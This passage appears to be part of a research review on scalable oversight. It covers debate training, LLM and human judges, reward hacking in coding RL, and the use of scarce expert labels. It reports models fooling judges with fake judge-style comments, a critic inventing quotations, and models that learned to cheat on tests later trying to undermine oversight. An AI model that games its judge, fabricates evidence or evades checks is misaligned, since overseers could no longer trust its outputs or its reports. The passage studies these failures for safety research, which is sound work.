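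In the baseline, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Averaging eight votes reduces random noise in the reward but does not correct an error that the judge makes every time.

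With debate, the judge stayed about as reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

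Bob did not reliably help the judge. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Even with these limits, he often complained about trivial ambiguities, although he had been told to confirm correct solutions. Against a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice reply made this judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues think that, without restrictions on the players, debate training will by default teach them to exploit the judge.

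Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel experiment by Wells and co-authors that had a similar result. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to mislead the judge with spurious critiques. Guan and Hou's attempt at prover-estimator debate failed, so the results of 2026 are mixed overall. All of these experiments used language models as judges, so they don't test whether the incentives proved for an ideal judge hold in training.

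Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the quality of the reward without training on it. In five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, they compared the judge's verdicts on code and logic puzzles with and without a critic. In three pairings, the critic helped the judge accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers while rejecting about as many right ones. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them.

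### When training rewards cheating

Training on outcomes that a program can check has become the standard way to improve a model after its initial training, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). To study the effects of faulty checks, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic (2025) trained models on coding tasks from the company's real training environments, where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on these tasks also behaved badly elsewhere. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine oversight, although nobody had rewarded them for any of this.

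Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, using coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest solutions failed. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat or where the researchers had closed the loopholes. The comparison between the environments with and without loopholes is the best evidence here for a low soundness error, because they differed mainly in whether cheating could earn a reward.

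The effect varies in strength. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at AISI. The models regularly learned to cheat, but only some became clearly more misaligned in other situations. In many of these experiments, the researchers had told the models about the loopholes, so the results are better evidence of what cheating leads to than of how often models would cheat unprompted.

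Another remedy leaves the faulty reward in place but tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. When MacDiarmid and co-authors tried this, the model did not become misaligned more broadly, though it still cheated on the task. Jose and Stastny confirmed this result, while Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

A verifier that checks the claim "this program passes the tests" will reward a useless program that passes bad tests, even if the verifier has zero soundness error. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* addresses this with an audit of the submitted code that can overrule the verifier.

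## Experiments with human judges and scarce expert labels, 2022–2026

The protocols treat the expert's answers as correct, so an expert's mistakes can make a check fail in the same way bad tests can. How serious this is depends on how often experts are wrong and whether they all make the same mistakes.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for an error in every check. In its main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser lists 100 requirements that the schedule must meet. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the records. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, which is 99% if the schedule violates one requirement. Let c be the lowest probability that the organiser executes a check correctly.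 A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Every passed check counts as evidence, and one failed check ends the review. The organiser accepts the claim once there is enough evidence to keep the risk of accepting a false one below a chosen level, however the model adapts its answers. This guarantee still holds if the organiser makes errors, but it requires somewhat more checks. For a risk of 5%, a perfect organiser needs 299 passed checks, and one who is right 90% of the time needs 332.

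The guarantee for true claims weakens far more, because a single mistake can reject a correct schedule. With 332 checks and 90% reliability, the guaranteed probability of acceptance is 0.9^332, which is less than one in 10^15. For a list this short, checking all 100 requirements twice is better than checking at random. It takes 200 checks and misses a conflict at most 1% of the time, if the organiser's errors in the two passes are independent.

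Both guarantees can still hold if each check is easy and likely to expose an error. The paper compares two ways to check the product of two matrices. A person who multiplies them directly and is correct 93.8% of the time may accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five short random tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time, reduce that limit to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. The paper assumes these reliability figures rather than measuring them.

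The value of c must hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model answers truthfully but presents the records in a confusing way, so an average success rate among past reviewers doesn't establish it. The paper's simulations used only language models as reviewers, and the reviewers' reliability depended on the task. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of a stronger model's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones.

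### Errors that voting can't remove

Suppose five lawyers each misjudge 10% of the clauses in a contract. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about only 0.9% of the clauses. Now suppose half of each lawyer's errors have a common cause, such as a recent ruling that none of them has read. All five are wrong about the same 5% of clauses, and each independently misjudges 5.3% of the rest. Each lawyer still misjudges 10% overall, but a majority of the five is now wrong about 5.1%, and a majority of 101 such lawyers would still be wrong about 5%.

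An ε-robust computation that tolerates wrong answers to 10% of its questions could withstand these shared errors, but they weaken the spot checks. To get a false result accepted, a model must give wrong answers to more than 10% of the questions, and up to half of those can match the lawyers' own mistakes. The checks can expose only the rest, so the verifier needs about 40 queries instead of 20. But an honest model that gives the true answer about every clause contradicts the lawyers 5% of the time and passes 40 checks with a probability of only 13%, so it has to learn the lawyers' mistakes to earn the reward reliably.

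*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also models a person as a probabilistic oracle. Repeating a question removes the noise, but it can't show that the most likely answer is wrong. The post therefore leaves protection against such errors to the procedure for consulting people, including when to consult them and how to train the judges, rather than to the interactive proof.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A post with the same title adds that debate and similar protocols may not work for such tasks because these protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

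### Non-experts with a model's help

The first experiment with large language models used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The researchers use the experts' answers only to score the results. Bowman and colleagues gave participants a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters and two sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialised exams. The other covered stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. Each set had four participants, after the researchers excluded one person per set who did far better than the others without help.

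| Accuracy | Exams, one person | Exams, vote of four | Stories, one person | Stories, vote of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 57.2% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| With the model | 75.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 86.0% |

The model alone scored at most 65.6% on the exams and 66.9% on the stories, so people using the model did better than either people or the model alone. On the exam questions, voting added nearly nine points when people worked alone but less than three when they all used the same model. We would expect this if the model led them to the same mistakes, though the samples are small. Combined votes on exam questions that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

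Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and offered a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages, and accuracy was highest when they had sent none. Some of the gain may therefore come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person spots no errors, but it provides no oversight of a model that knows more than the person about everything.

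In one experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

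When GPT-4 was wrong, participants on average became more confident in its answer after their research. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. If these participants had voted, they would probably have endorsed many of the same errors, even though they worked separately. In a few-query protocol, the verifier can reduce this risk by asking the expert the question without revealing the model's answer.

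### Debates before human judges

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. They could support their arguments with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The quotations revealed up to 1.8% of the story per round, and a session averaged about 1,000 words. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single person argued for one answer. The debates were also about a third shorter.

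The errors suggest that debate might improve with better debaters. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of the errors arose because the adviser had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled adviser would obscure it better. But when GPT-4 played the debaters and advisers, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two methods.

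*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference between debate and consultancy, using a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, which picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. The stories had a median length of roughly 5,000 words (about 7,000 tokens), and the judges read at most 900 words of argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help. People who can read the full story get at least 89% of such questions right. When a language model was the judge, its verdicts became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did.

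In both studies, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and the judge could trust quotations from it. A verified quotation works much like an oracle's answer because neither debater can fake it. In a 2024 study by Kenton and co-authors, when no text was hidden from the judges, they did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

Later experiments used questions on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate made people more accurate at judging claims about COVID-19, while consultancy did not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 507 human decisions on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with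 a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in up to 600 words, without verified quotations.

| Study | Without help, or beforehand | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
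| Carro and colleagues | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

The 16-point gain in the last row is statistically significant, but part of it may be luck. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, and people who partly guess tend to score closer to 50% when they answer again. With about a hundred judges per condition, 58% is only about one and a half standard errors above chance.

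An accuracy of 57.6% is also far below the reliability that the theorems assume. If each judge were right 57.6% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 230 judges to be right 99% of the time. In practice, voting in small groups raised accuracy to 62.5%, or to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Confident judgments were more accurate, and the 28% that people were most sure of were right 75% of the time.

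Language models were not a good substitute for these judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Panels of seven model judges were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion helped seven-judge panels of different models and slightly harmed panels of identical ones. Carro and colleagues had told some judges to start from false beliefs, so the panel results do not show how often the models would make the same errors without that instruction.

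### Finding the error as well as the wrong answer

A judge can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions in which experts marked or described the errors. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming. The fifth covers a mix of law, surgery and Lojban, and experts annotated nearly 5,000 individual sentences for it.

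In a test on 382 solutions to graduate-level science questions, half of them flawed, the best model named the same first error as the experts in 69% of the flawed solutions. GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at saying what was wrong. Doubly-efficient debate depends on the second ability, because Bob wins only if he names a false step. If he found the error in 69% of flawed solutions, Alice would win with the other 31%.

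The human results suggest that a single expert's judgment should not be treated as ground truth. For each flawed medical answer, a group of clinicians agreed on the error. A single clinician identified that error in 34% of the answers, and the best model did so in 80%. When an argument reached the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason, programmers described the same flaw as the reference in 26% of cases, and the best model did so in 40%. Some of this disagreement may arise because an argument can have more than one fault, and because a language model decided whether two descriptions matched.

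Researchers could use the datasets to test whether a debater points to the real flaw and whether the judge rejects the solution because of it. However, many of the errors are ordinary model mistakes or ones that people and models inserted on purpose. A model trained to win debates might hide its errors better, so success on these datasets would not show that obfuscated arguments are harmless.

### Estimating an average error rate from a few labels

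If a developer only needs to know how often a model is wrong, statistics offers a cheaper method than a proof protocol. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023, combines many cheap model judgments with a small random sample of expert labels. The experts' labels measure how far off the cheap judgments are on average, and the developer corrects the total accordingly:

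error rate ≈ (share of all outputs that the cheap judge flags) + (share of the sample that experts call wrong − share of the sample that the cheap judge flags).

Suppose a cheap judge flags 9% of 100,000 outputs as wrong, and experts then review 400 of the outputs, picked at random, and find 40 wrong. The judge had flagged 26 of those 40 and 6 good outputs, for a total of 32. The correction is (40 − 32)/400, or 2 percentage points, which raises the estimated error rate from 9% to 11%.

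The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree, and here they disagree on 20 of the 400 outputs. The standard error is about 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.8% to 13.2%. The 400 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 10%, with an interval from 7.1% to 12.9%. Without the judge, an interval as narrow as the first would take about 720 expert labels.

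The interval is valid even if the judge is biased, as long as the sample is random. A poor judge only makes the interval wider. But the method treats the experts' labels as correct, so any errors the experts share carry over into the estimate.

An average also gives little information about any single output. If a model inserts a harmful clause into 20 of the 100,000 contracts it writes, the experts' sample has only an 8% chance of including any of those 20, and the estimated error rate hardly changes. A soundness error, by contrast, is an upper limit on the probability of accepting any given wrong output, including one that a model has chosen because it was unlikely to be checked.

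The two methods can work together. If fully labelling one output takes 5,000 expert judgments, labelling 400 outputs takes two million. For a task that tolerates wrong answers to 30% of its questions, a few-query check could supply each label with 80 queries, or 32,000 in total.

### Training with scarce expert feedback

When a judge substitutes for the expert, a low average error can be enough for training, but that average changes as the model learns to exploit the judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied tasks that an expert can judge, but not often enough to score every output. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments. Stronger Claude models acted as the expert.

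The training alternated between two stages. First, the model trained against an automated judge built from a copy of itself. Then the expert wrote detailed feedback on new outputs, and the researchers used it to update the judge. Without these updates, the model soon learned to produce outputs that the judge scored higher and the expert scored lower.

Success was measured as a share of the improvement from training on the expert's own scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs.

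| Method | Stories: improvement recovered | Plans: improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback in the judge's instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge retrained on expert feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

A judge trained only on the expert's scores, without the written feedback, was easier to exploit. When the researchers put the feedback into the judge's instructions, choosing the outputs where the judge and the expert disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random.

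Even the reduced numbers would be a lot of work for human experts. Recovering 80% of the improvement on the stories took roughly 7,500 graded outputs, or 1,250 hours at ten minutes each. The study also used the same expert to supply the feedback and to measure success. If that expert has a systematic blind spot, the updated judge can learn it, and the measured improvement will look just as good.
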